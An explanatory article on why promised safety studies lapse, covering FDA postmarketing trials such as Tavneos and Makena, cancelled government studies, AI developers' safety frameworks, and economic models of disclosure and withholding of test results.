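# Why promised safety studies are dropped or delayed, and how the omissions are found

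## What a promised safety study is and how one can go missing

In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare group of autoimmune diseases that inflame the blood vessels, on condition that the manufacturer run a further safety trial. The plan called for 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the manufacturer had enrolled 21, according to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*.

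The Tavneos trial is a promised safety study, meaning a study, test or safety report that a named body has publicly or formally committed to producing. Regulators ask for such studies because some harms appear only after years of use, or only once far more people take a product than any trial could enrol. Withholding every drug until those harms are known would also hurt patients, especially those with no good alternative, so regulators allow the product onto the market in exchange for a promise to study it further. Governments, expert committees and AI developers make similar promises. An omission is a promised safety study that, for whatever reason, did not start, stopped early, is running late, or finished without being disclosed.

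### From promise to publication

A notice in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's journal of rules and notices, lists four dates that a company should include in its schedule for a study after approval. These are the dates when the company will submit the protocol (the written plan of who takes part and what the researchers measure), finish recruiting patients or start an animal study, complete the study, and submit the final report. Counting the initial promise and publication, a study has six stages and can stall at any of them.

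The promise to study Tavneos's safety is in FDA's *NDA Approval*, the letter that allowed the drug onto the market. The agency ordered a randomised controlled trial of at least five years to look for liver injury and severe allergic reactions because, it said, spontaneous side-effect reports would not be enough to assess those dangers. The schedule set a final protocol for May 2022, an interim report for May 2030, completion for December 2030 and a final report for September 2031. The trial is well behind, but its final report is not due for about five years. The letter sets no milestones between May 2022 and May 2030, not even for recruitment. If the trial must follow each patient for five years, which the wording leaves open, the last of the 300 had to join by December 2025 for it to finish on schedule.

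Other promised studies have stalled or fallen behind at different stages. KFF Health News found late studies for which the manufacturer was still developing a plan. The FDA accepted a protocol in 2019 for a study in children of the CustomFlex Artificial Iris, an eye implant, but in August 2026 the agency's page still showed zero patients. A study of the Scandinavian Total Ankle Replacement started under a protocol from 2009 but enrolled 142 people against a minimum of 500. Pfizer's study of the covid drug Paxlovid in pregnant women was due to finish by the end of 2024 but missed the dates for both completion and final report. Pfizer told KFF Health News that it remains committed to submitting results. The final report on Oxaydo, an opioid painkiller designed to deter abuse, was due in 2016. In 2022 the FDA sent a letter about the company's failure to respond, and the agency's database still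 listed the study as delayed after the drug had gone off the market.

Publication is the easiest stage to forget. The FDA can accept a company's final report even if no journal article or public summary exists.

A promised safety study can be missing because nobody ran it or because somebody ran it and withheld the results. Outsiders may not be able to tell which happened, since they have no results to read either way. If the results were withheld, disclosing them would be enough, but if nobody ran the study, it still has to be done before anyone can know the answer.

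Official records can mislead about which of the two has happened. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to review its backlog of unfinished studies, and the agency's records for drugs initially listed 63% of them as not yet begun. A contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, then checked the files and found that many of these entries were wrong. According to the reports page of FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, only 14% had not begun, and the FDA already had final reports on 36%, which were awaiting its decision.

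Tavneos is also an example of non-disclosure. FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) describes what happened to ADVOCATE, the 331-patient trial on which the approval was based. The trial's database closed on 5 November 2019, and the first analysis did not show that the drug was superior to the standard steroid treatment after a year (p = 0.1025; significance required p < 0.05). Staff at the original manufacturer, ChemoCentryx, could by then see which treatment each patient had received. They picked nine patients to have their outcomes judged again, and five patients on the drug were changed from failures to successes. The company closed the database again on 20 November, and the new analysis was significant (p = 0.0132). ChemoCentryx submitted only that analysis, and the FDA did not learn of the first until 2025, from an expert report that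 plaintiffs had filed in a shareholder lawsuit.

Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts to the FDA but maintains that the changes corrected errors and that the data are accurate. The hidden analysis was about whether the drug works, so it was not a promised safety study in the sense used here. Checking the number of patients or the completion date would have done little to expose it, because by those measures ADVOCATE was a finished trial with a full report.

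Meanwhile, the question the safety trial was meant to answer became more pressing. By October 2024 the FDA had identified 76 cases of liver injury that it judged possibly or probably due to Tavneos, eight of them fatal. The cases came from the company's safety database, the medical literature and the agency's own reporting system. Case reports like these can establish that a harm occurs, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs compared with other treatment. A randomised trial with a control group is designed to measure that difference.

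### The FDA's status words

The FDA uses seven status labels to track post-approval studies, and most counts of late studies depend on these labels. The definitions below follow the status page of the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | No patient has enrolled and no animal has received a dose, but the planned start date has not passed |
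| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule |
| Terminated | The company ended the study early and has not submitted a final report |
| Submitted | The company has sent in a final report, and the FDA has not yet given its decision |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has reviewed the final report and is satisfied that the company met the terms |
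| Released | The FDA has freed the company from the duty, because the study is no longer feasible or would no longer give useful information |

The term "delayed" needs the most careful reading. The FDA measures delay against the original schedule, so a study can count as delayed even if the agency has granted an extension. But the agency judges each phase separately, so a study that recruits late and then catches up in the next phase loses the label. The term therefore covers both a study that is a few months behind on recruitment and one whose final report is ten years late. Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for the US health department, told KFF Health News that a delay "should not be treated as evidence" of an unresolved safety problem, which is fair going by the definition alone.

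The FDA also groups fulfilled and released studies as "closed" and all others as "open", so a high closure rate doesn't necessarily mean a high completion rate. In *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the FDA counts 1,525 drug studies from before the 2007 law as closed, including 406 from which it had released companies.

According to that review, the FDA can also release a company from a study when the product's own application has been withdrawn. This could apply to Tavneos, whose approval the FDA proposed to withdraw in April 2026. Amgen has asked for a hearing. Wexler reported in August 2026, in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*, that the European Union had already revoked its authorisation. The drug is also leaving the Canadian market, with supply to existing patients until May 2027, according to Health Canada's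 *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. If the US approval is also withdrawn, the FDA could release the company from the safety trial, and a study with 21 known patients would then count as closed. The FDA keeps fulfilled and released studies on its website for no more than a year, so anyone looking later would need an old copy of the list.

### Who makes the promises, and how binding they are

Drug companies make the most formal promises. A postmarketing requirement is a study that the FDA legally requires after approval; a postmarketing commitment is one that the company agrees to do without being legally required to. The FDA can impose a requirement on several grounds:

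- accelerated approval, where the agency accepts early evidence on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit
- studies in children that the FDA allowed the company to put off until after the approval for adults
- approvals that rest on animal tests of effectiveness, because testing in people was not feasible or ethical
- since 2007, a known or suspected serious risk, or the need to look for an unexpected one.

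In the Tavneos letter, both kinds of promise rest on the same trial. The trial's safety results are a requirement, and its results on long-term effectiveness are a commitment. For both, the company must send the FDA a status report every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of approval. The questions-and-answers page of FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* explains that these reports continue until the agency states in writing that the company has fulfilled the promise or been released from it. If the company has failed to do the study, the report must give reasons. The count of 21 patients comes from one of these reports.

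Governments make promises to legislatures. For example, the 2007 law requires the FDA to review its backlog of old studies every year and report to Congress on which to revise or drop. If an agency breaks such a promise, the legislature cannot take the agency's product off the market, and has mostly political remedies, such as hearings, budget decisions and public embarrassment.

Promises from advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts convened by a government body, are less binding. Their usual job is to give an opinion. In May 2021, the FDA presented the Tavneos evidence to an 18-member committee. The members split on whether the drug was effective and safe, and the decision remained the FDA's. When a committee tells the public that it will review a question or commission a study, often little besides its own minutes and work plan commits it to doing so.

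Among the documents in which AI developers make their promises are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a certain threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. A model reaches its High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, it promises to have safeguards in place while the model is still in development.

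*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. Nine state when or how often the developer will run its tests, and all twelve provide for later changes. In the drug system, the FDA keeps the original schedule and measures delay against it. An AI developer that revises its framework, however, can change the promise along with the deadline, and an outsider who has only the current version may not notice.

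A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's report on a particular model's capabilities, tests and risks, usually published around the time of release. Of the stages above, the framework covers the promise and a rough protocol, and the card covers both the final report and publication. A drug company's unpublished report may at least be in the FDA's files, but if an AI developer releases no card, the public often can't tell whether it never ran the tests or ran them and kept the results private.

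These promises were voluntary at first. Developers started to publish frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to steps that include defining measurable levels of risk.

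### Three explanations

A promised study can go missing for three reasons. The organization that owes it may benefit from delay, because it keeps its sales, product or reputation while the work is unfinished, and a bad result could take them away. The study may have become impossible or pointless, for example because there were too few patients or the product was no longer available. Or the organization may not have had to finish the study, because no one with the power to enforce the deadline did so.

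These three explanations can all be true at once, though people often argue for one against the others. The first concerns what whoever promised the study wants, the second what stands in the way, and the third what happens when the work falls behind.

All three explanations could apply to Tavneos. Sales reached $459 million in 2025, up 62% on the year before, according to BioSpace's *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts* (2026), and the drug kept selling while the trial had 21 patients. Amgen had reason to protect those sales, although they were only about 1% of its revenue. The disease is also rare. Amgen cited the "unique challenges" of developing drugs for rare diseases when it asked for its hearing, according to BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*, though it was defending the drug there and not explaining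 the slow trial. And because the approval letter set no recruitment date and the final report is not due until 2031, the FDA had little basis for acting on a missed deadline.

The disease's rarity cannot fully explain the shortfall, because ADVOCATE recruited 331 patients with the same disease before approval. Recruitment may well have become harder afterwards, when patients could get the drug on prescription without risking a place in the control group. The public fight over the drug's approval does not explain the shortfall either, since the count of 21 dates from before the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos in January 2026. Weighing the explanations properly would require knowing how many hospitals were recruiting, how many patients they approached and how many refused, and a database entry of "delayed" gives none of these figures.

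## The view that studies lapse because delay pays

Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard Medical School professor who has analysed post-approval studies, told KFF Health News that manufacturers can profit from delay because they can keep selling a product while the study is unfinished.

This argument is based on what each possible result is worth to the company. Before approval, a company wants its trials to finish quickly because it can't sell the drug without them. After approval, a good result is worth less, though it may make a conditional approval permanent and reassure some doctors and insurers. A bad result can bring a new warning, lost prescriptions, lawsuits or withdrawal. Without a result, sales stay roughly where they are and the company saves the cost of the study. A bad result therefore costs the company more than no result, so the company has less reason to hurry the more it doubts its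 product.

A study can fall behind without anyone planning it if managers give it less money and attention than they would give a trial they had to finish before selling the product. They might recruit at fewer hospitals or take months to replace a contractor. Each of these choices could also have an innocent explanation, so the view is hard to prove in any single case.

Penalties could discourage delay, but Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome wrote in a study of confirmatory trials, which HCPLive covered, that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays". A company can also run a trial slowly for years without missing a deadline if it negotiates a long schedule with the FDA. Jerry Avorn, also of Harvard Medical School, complained in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* that the agency had allowed nine years for the follow-up trial of Aduhelm,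 an Alzheimer's drug.

The argument applies to any organisation that earns money from a product while tests are outstanding, not only to drug companies. Staff at the AI developer Anthropic have described commercial pressure at the company.

### The $18 billion estimate

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimates how much Medicare and Medicaid were spending on drugs with overdue trials. Medicare is public insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes.

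The FDA's drug centre gave accelerated approval to 278 drug applications between 1992 and the end of 2021. Using the FDA's public database as of May 2022, the inspector general's staff found that 104 of these had incomplete confirmatory trials. In 35 of the 104, covering 18 drugs, at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date. Insurance claims for those 18 drugs from 2018 to 2021 totalled more than $18 billion, including over $14 billion from Medicare and nearly $3.6 billion from Medicaid, according to Myshko (2022), in *OIG*. The staff counted only claims whose drug and diagnosis codes matched the use that had received accelerated approval.

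Matching the diagnosis matters because many of these drugs have several uses, some of which the FDA has approved on full evidence. Rome told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that 87% of Medicare spending on a group of 66 accelerated-approval drugs went to drugs that also had a standard approval for another use. Without the diagnosis codes, the inspector general would have counted a lot of spending unrelated to the late trials.

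Even so, the $18 billion does not measure what companies gained from delay. It is spending rather than profit, and because the trials were overdue as of May 2022, some of the earlier spending may date from when they were still on schedule. More importantly, some of the drugs probably work, and their makers gained little from delay because they would have kept their sales if the trials had finished on time. The gain from delay is only the revenue that a prompt bad result would have stopped, which nobody can calculate until the results are in.

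Figures in MMIT's *CMS Spends Billions on Drugs Granted FDA Accelerated Approval* suggest that companies can also profit from finishing their studies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) spent $68 billion through 2020 on 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017, and 75% of that came after the FDA had converted the drug to standard approval. Sales may have been growing anyway, so this doesn't prove that conversion raised them. But it does mean that a company confident in its drug has no obvious reason to fear the trial. The view that delay pays is therefore most plausible for companies that expect a bad result or aren't sure of a good one.

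### Makena

Four of the applications in the inspector general's count had trials that were five to nearly twelve years late. One was for Makena, on which Medicaid alone had spent nearly $700 million.

Makena was an injection of the hormone drug hydroxyprogesterone caproate. In February 2011, the FDA gave it accelerated approval for women pregnant with one baby who had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth. The evidence was a trial that a network of academic hospitals ran between 1999 and 2002, in which the drug cut repeat preterm births by about a third. A later delivery is a benefit only if the baby is healthier, and the trial was too small to establish that. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean fewer deaths and serious illnesses among newborns, and required the company to confirm it.

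Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020) reported the confirmatory trial in *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*. The trial included 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first trial, at 93 centres in nine countries. Of these women, 1,130 received weekly injections of the drug and 578 received a placebo.

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
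|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Newborn death or serious complication | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Fetal or early infant death | 1.7% | 1.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The last row shows the trial's main safety outcome. The trial was designed to rule out a doubling of such deaths, and it did. But Makena had other risks, including blood clots, and without a benefit to outweigh them, the FDA considered any risk unacceptable.

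The result came late for patients and at a convenient time for the seller. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) traces the timeline. The FDA originally expected the company to complete its two required studies in 2016 and 2018, and later extended each date by two years. AMAG Pharmaceuticals bought Makena in 2014 for $675 million and sold $251.6 million of it in 2015, $334.1 million in 2016 and $387.2 million in 2017. According to Contemporary OB/GYN, the drug was protected from competitors as a treatment for a rare condition until 3 February 2018. The trial's last patient visit was eight months later, and AMAG announced in March 2019 that the trial had failed.

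The details of the trial weaken what looks like a very good case for the view that delay pays. The first woman joined in November 2009, more than a year before approval, so the company had not waited to start. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) describes how hard it was to enrol American women once they could get the drug on prescription without risking a placebo. Only 391 participants were in the United States, while 60% of the total came from Russia and Ukraine. The product also changed hands repeatedly, and Medical Economics reports that the inspector general named such changes as a common obstacle to finishing trials.

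So sales made the delay profitable and also helped to cause it. AMAG could benefit from slow recruitment without doing anything to slow it, and nothing in the published record shows that AMAG or the earlier owners did. They were also not withholding a bad result during those years, because the trial had no interim analysis of whether the drug worked.

Events after the trial result fit the view better. In October 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted 16 to 0 that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit to newborns, and 9 to 7 that the FDA should withdraw the drug, Makena. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. Covis Pharma, which took over Makena in 2021, argued that the trial was badly designed and wanted to keep the drug on the market for higher-risk women while it ran another trial. The FDA estimated that a new trial would take at least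 as long as the first, which had lasted nearly a decade. Rachel Sachs, a law professor at Washington University, said in Axios' *Preterm birth drug saga reflects concerns with FDA's fast-track process* (2022) that these problems were not unique to Makena but that its manufacturer had taken them further than others.

There was also a real scientific argument for keeping the drug available. The trial's planners had assumed 30% of women on placebo would deliver before 35 weeks, but only 11.5% did, which suggests the participants were at lower risk than the women in the first trial. Five of the six practising obstetricians on the 2019 committee voted to keep the drug available while the company gathered more data. The FDA replied that the trial was still large enough to detect a worthwhile effect, and that its analyses found no benefit in any group, including American women, Black women and those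 at highest risk.

The hearing took place in October 2022. According to RAPS, Covis agreed in March 2023 to withdraw Makena voluntarily. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* dates the agency's final decision to 6 April 2023, twelve years after approval and four years after the company announced that the trial had failed. Part of Medicaid's $700 million must therefore be the cost of acting slowly on a known result, although the inspector general counted it as spending on a drug with an overdue trial.

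### How much a company gains by hiding a result

A company that already has a bad result can simply say nothing, but this works only if buyers don't assume the worst. If buyers know that every firm has a result, they will take silence as a sign of a bad one. The firms with the best results publish them, buyers lower their opinion of the rest, and the best of the remaining firms then gain by publishing too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the firms with the worst results are silent.

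Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information. The one later economists have used most is that outsiders can't be sure a manager has any information. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) summarises the set-up as one in which some sellers have information and the rest have none, and only part of what sellers know reaches the market. Dye wrote about information such as earnings forecasts, which can move a share price without changing what the firm will earn. A hidden product danger does change the firm's earnings, so the application to safety comes from later work, including Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010).

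A small example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a safe product is worth 100 to buyers and a harmful one 20, and the odds are even, so a product that nobody has tested is worth 60. Half of all firms have a test result. Those with good results publish them and get 100. The silent firms are then the 50% with no result, whose products are worth 60 on average, and the 25% with a bad result, whose products are worth 20. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they value any silent firm's product at the average:

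(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 46.7

A firm with a bad result gains 26.7 by hiding it, because it gets 46.7 instead of the 20 it would get by publishing. Firms with nothing to hide bear part of the cost, because buyers value their products at 46.7 instead of 60.

If 90% of firms have a result, the same calculation gives (0.1 × 60 + 0.45 × 20) / 0.55 = 27.3, so a firm gains only 7.3 by hiding a bad result. In general, if a share *q* of firms have a result, the gain from hiding a bad one is 40(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*/2).

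| Share of firms with a result | Value of a silent firm's product | Gain from hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9 | 37.9 |
| 50% | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| 90% | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

A company gains most from hiding a trial result when missing results are common. If many trials are behind schedule because patients are hard to find, a company that has finished its trial and dislikes the result can appear to be still recruiting. This is one reason delays matter even if most of them are justified. Reliable public information about which studies have finished would make such hiding much harder, even if the results themselves went unpublished.

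### Why a duty to publish can stop the testing

Even if companies had to publish whatever they found, they could avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it.

Suppose a test of the same products costs 5 and buyers value untested ones at 60. If the firm may hide a bad result, testing brings it 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 75 after the cost of the test. If it must publish, testing brings 100 or 20, an average of 55 after the same cost. Not testing brings 60, so the firm tests only if it may hide a bad result.

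The 75 depends on buyers not realising that firms are hiding results. Once they realise this, they pay silent firms less. If everyone knows that any firm can test for 5, all firms end up testing, a silent firm's product is worth only 20, and firms average 55. They would all be better off if nobody tested, but a firm that refused on its own would look as if it had something to hide. A duty to publish lets firms skip testing without arousing that suspicion, because buyers can then take silence to mean that a firm has no result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) described this paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, where a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. They assumed that testing was free. The cost added here gives firms a definite reason to prefer ignorance.

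Shavell argued in 1994 that firms have more incentive to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it. He and Polinsky later asked whether the public could be better off without a duty to disclose. In their model, the cost of testing varies, and some firms find it too expensive. A firm that reports nothing may not have tested, so firms with bad results can hide them. A duty to publish reduces testing, but some firms still test because knowing their product's risk helps them set a better price.

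They found that either rule can be better for society. A duty to publish lets buyers learn the bad results as well as the good ones, but fewer firms test under it. Buyers learn of more good results under voluntary disclosure because more firms test, so they can buy safe products that they would otherwise have avoided. Voluntary disclosure is better if that benefit outweighs the harm from hidden bad results and the extra testing isn't too expensive. The choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must compensate buyers for all harm, whether or not the firms were careless, because buyers then have no reason to care about the risk.

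Polinsky and Shavell also accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. A promised safety study is an attempt at such control. Their objection is therefore weak against publishing the results of studies that the FDA legally requires, but stronger where testing is voluntary, as with many of the tests that AI developers run. Even a legal duty to test covers only what the regulator thought to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier.

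The same figures show that delay pays well only if buyers think better of the product than the evidence justifies, so Kesselheim's argument depends on that condition. If buyers value an unfinished product at its true average of 60, a company that finishes the test and publishes gets 55, so waiting saves it only the cost of the test. If doctors and insurers instead take approval as proof of safety and value the product at 90, waiting is worth 35 more than finishing.

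Some proposals try to change this. MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, has recommended that manufacturers give the programme larger rebates on accelerated-approval drugs until the drugs receive full approval, and its Medicare counterpart has discussed capping what Medicare pays, according to Axios. In the example, if payment for the unfinished product fell below 55, the company would do better to finish the test.

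All of these models simplify by assuming that firms care only about profit, and that buyers know the odds and draw sensible conclusions from silence. In medicine, though, a doctor chooses the drug, an insurer pays for most of it and the patient bears the risk, so it isn't clear who would think less of a company for staying silent. The models also assume that published results are true, which the substituted analysis in the Tavneos application was not, if the FDA's account is right. Each firm chooses only once and the models leave out timing, so they are better at explaining why firms hide results or don't run tests than why a trial runs four years late.

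### Delays that earn nobody anything

The view is weakest at explaining studies that lapse when the company no longer sells the drug. Proamatine, a drug for low blood pressure on standing, received accelerated approval in 1996 and was another of the four applications with very late trials. Its original manufacturer had stopped selling it, while other companies sold generic copies. According to Myshko, the inspector general's staff suggested that this had removed the manufacturer's incentive to finish the trial. The company earned nothing from the delay, but it would have had to spend money to finish the trial and would have earned nothing from doing so.

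Companies sometimes give up the approval instead of doing the study. According to Brennan, the FDA withdrew its approval of the fertility drug Luveris in 2016, and of one use of the painkiller Celebrex in 2012, because nobody had completed the required studies. A simple comparison of costs and benefits explains these cases too, but "delay pays" doesn't describe them, because the companies gave up the revenue.

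Lapses by government agencies and advisory committees are harder to explain this way. A committee protects no sales by dropping a promised review, and the FDA earned nothing from the final reports that were still awaiting its decision when Booz Allen Hamilton checked its backlog. Defenders of the view can reply that such bodies want to protect their reputations and budgets or avoid controversy, and sometimes that will be true. But if satisfying any motive counts as a benefit of delay, no lapse could be evidence against the view.

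The narrower claim, that companies delay or hide studies to protect sales, can be tested. If it is true, the missing studies should be unfavourable more often than the finished ones, as critics suspect of the pesticide studies that manufacturers did not disclose to European regulators. If rare diseases and slow recruitment are the main causes, the difference should be much smaller.

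## The view that studies lapse for sound reasons

Regulators and companies argue that many promised studies fall behind or end for reasons unrelated to protecting sales. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that FDA officials made this case in 2017, during a dispute with outside researchers over how to count late studies. The officials said that scientific advances, new standards of care and new clinical information can affect whether a study is feasible, what design it needs and whether it is still needed.

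The most obvious obstacle is recruitment. A trial needs patients who have the condition, meet the entry rules, live near a participating hospital and agree to join. If too few do, the trial drags on for years or ends without enough data to answer its question.

A rival treatment can stop a trial even when there are plenty of patients. Once doctors have good evidence that another drug works for a serious illness, they generally can't ask half the participants to take a placebo instead. The company could compare its drug with the rival, but two drugs that both work usually differ less from each other than either does from a placebo. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect, so halving the difference raises the number from 300 to 1,200.

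While a study is running, its methods can also become outdated, or other researchers can answer its question. A study is worth doing only if some possible result would change what somebody does. The study of the painkiller Oxaydo, for example, could no longer change how doctors prescribed the drug once it had left the market.

### The artificial iris

The CustomFlex Artificial Iris replaces the coloured part of the eye in people who have lost it or were born without it. Its study in children had still enrolled nobody by August 2026. Barbara Fant works for Clinical Research Consultants, the firm the FDA sent its approval letter to. She told KFF Health News that post-approval studies are difficult because aniridia, being born without all or part of the iris, is so rare.

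A rough calculation shows how much of a problem that is. Aniridia affects about one in 50,000 to 100,000 people in the United States, according to FDAnews' *FDA Approves First Artificial Iris*. The study was open to patients aged 3 to 21, and about 80 million Americans are in that age range, so between 800 and 1,600 of them have aniridia. Suppose that a quarter of these are suitable for the surgery, that a quarter of those live close enough to a participating hospital to keep returning for five years, and that half of the families approached agree. These fractions are guesses, but even with the higher count of patients they leave very few:

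1,600 × ¼ × ¼ × ½ = 50

With the lower count, the study would get 25. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a complication that affects 1 patient in 100, researchers would need 299 patients, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That is nearly a fifth of all young people with aniridia in the United States on the higher count, and more than a third on the lower. With 50 patients, researchers could expect to catch only complications that affect about 6% of patients or more. Waiting wouldn't help much, since only about 36 to 72 babies with aniridia are born in the country each year.

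Rarity could therefore explain why a study failed to recruit 299 people, but not why it recruited none. If researchers could expect 25 recruits, the probability of getting none by chance would be about 1 in 70 billion. Even if they expected only three, it would be about 5%. More likely, hospitals weren't recruiting or the entry rules excluded almost everyone.

Some patients without aniridia also need the implant, for example after losing an iris to injury or tumour surgery. The trial before approval included 389 adults and children with various iris defects, according to the FDA.

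Delay can also make a study harder to do. Veeva, a company that makes software for clinical trials, lists the study with a separate group for people from the earlier trial. Children from that trial could join only if they had had the implant for 60 months or less. Since they had all enrolled before the FDA approved the device on 30 May 2018, any who had not joined by around the middle of 2023 were no longer eligible. The count of zero may not include this separate group. Fant said the companies are now working with the FDA on other ways to meet the requirement.

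### The National Children's Study

The US National Children's Study had plenty of potential participants. Congress authorised it in the Children's Health Act of 2000, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, planned to follow 100,000 children from the womb to age 21. Researchers would record what the children were exposed to, along with biological and social influences, and see which children developed health problems. The size mattered because many childhood illnesses are uncommon. A condition that affects 1 child in 1,000 would produce about 100 cases among 100,000 children, but only five or six among 5,700.

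The pilot, the Vanguard Study, included 5,700 children at 40 centres. After criticism, the organisers completely changed how they enrolled families and brought in new leaders, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The main study never began. *US cancels plan to study 100 000 children from “womb” to age 21* (McCarthy, 2014) puts the money allocated at more than $1.3 billion, while Fierce Biotech's *NIH's children's health study ends as a $1.2B disaster* gives a slightly lower total. The larger figure is about $228,000 per child in the pilot, although some of the money paid for developing the main study.

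In June 2014 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, raised concerns about the study's design, methods and management. These problems had pushed up the projected cost, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Cancels Children's Study After 10 Years Of Work*. But the panel also saw potential for the study to add substantially to scientific knowledge, as Landrigan and Baker (2015) noted in *The National Children's Study*.

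COSSA's *NIH Discontinues the National Children's Study* says that Francis Collins, the NIH director, then set up a working group to evaluate whether the study was feasible "as currently outlined", given the agency's budget. On 12 December 2014 the group reported that it was not, and Collins ended the study the same day. The reviewers criticised its sampling as "overly complex", according to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper. Collins told advisers that the study had become "a Christmas tree with every possible ornament placed upon it". He blamed management by multiple committees, outdated science and technology, and excessive cost at a time of austerity.

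Critics accepted much of this description but disagreed about who was responsible. Undark (2016), a science magazine, reported complaints of dysfunctional management, constantly changing objectives and weak support from NIH leaders. Ellen Silbergeld, who had served on a federal advisory committee for the study, said that too many people had added their own wishes to it without thinking enough about what it could achieve. According to the critique in Medical Xpress, even a flawed study could have taught researchers a great deal about children's exposure to pollutants.

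The $1.3 billion was gone whether or not the study continued, so the decision depended on how much the next billion would buy. The reviewers had good grounds to think that another design would buy more. However, Collins had asked only about the study in its existing form. A negative answer could justify cancelling that plan, but not giving up on the aim of following a very large group of children. The working group made the same distinction, and urged the NIH to support new designs that could make the original goals more achievable and affordable. KFF Health News noted that the agency might spend the money on research unrelated to children's health. In 2016 the NIH started the Environmental influences on Child Health Outcomes programme, which combines data from many existing studies of children.

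### Cancer near nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ended a much cheaper study nine months later. In 2010 it had asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine cancer risk among people living near the nuclear facilities it licenses. The NRC wanted a more thorough and up-to-date study than a 1990 National Cancer Institute report because some people were still worried about the small amounts of radiation that nuclear plants release.

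The Academy's first committee found several obstacles to such research but described ways to do it if the NRC decided to go ahead. The next step was a pilot at six nuclear plants and a fuel site. According to the National Academies, the pilot would test two designs. An ecologic study would compare cancer rates between areas without tracking individuals' exposure. A case-control study would compare children who had cancer with similar children who did not, to see whether those with cancer had been born closer to a plant.

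By September 2015 the NRC had spent $1.5 million. Finishing the pilot would take more than three years and cost $8 million, and the pilot and the national study together could take eight to ten years, according to the Associated Press (2015). When the NRC (2015) announced it was ending the work, it called the work impractical because of the time and resources needed and the agency's tight budget. Brian Sheron, the NRC's research director, said the Academy didn't expect to have answers before the end of the decade.

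There was also reason to doubt that the answers would be useful, because childhood cancers are rare and few children live close to any one plant. If researchers expected 25 cases near a group of plants, chance alone would often move the count up or down by about five, the square root of 25. A real increase of 10% would add only two or three cases, too few to detect reliably. The NRC later said the study was unlikely to produce usable results in a reasonable time.

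The campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2015) accused the NRC of hiding vital information, and said that European studies had repeatedly shown more childhood leukaemia around operating plants. The Day's *NRC cancels study of cancer risk in communities near nuclear power plants* reports that Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director for operations, cited studies from Canada and five European countries in a report of 21 August 2015. Those studies found no increased risk attributable to the plants' releases or to radiation exposure. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because leukaemia could be more common near some plants for a reason other than radiation.

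The Day also reported a critic's view that $8 million was "a drop in the bucket" for an agency with a $1 billion budget. That is less than 1% of one year's budget, but it would have covered only the rest of the pilot. NRC slides listed the cost of the full study as unknown.

The same slides describe a possible substitute, an update of the 1990 report that the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements had offered to complete in two to three years for about $1 million. It would have helped the NRC talk to the public about cancer deaths, but would have lacked the additional information the agency had originally asked for. The September announcement didn't mention this or any other replacement.

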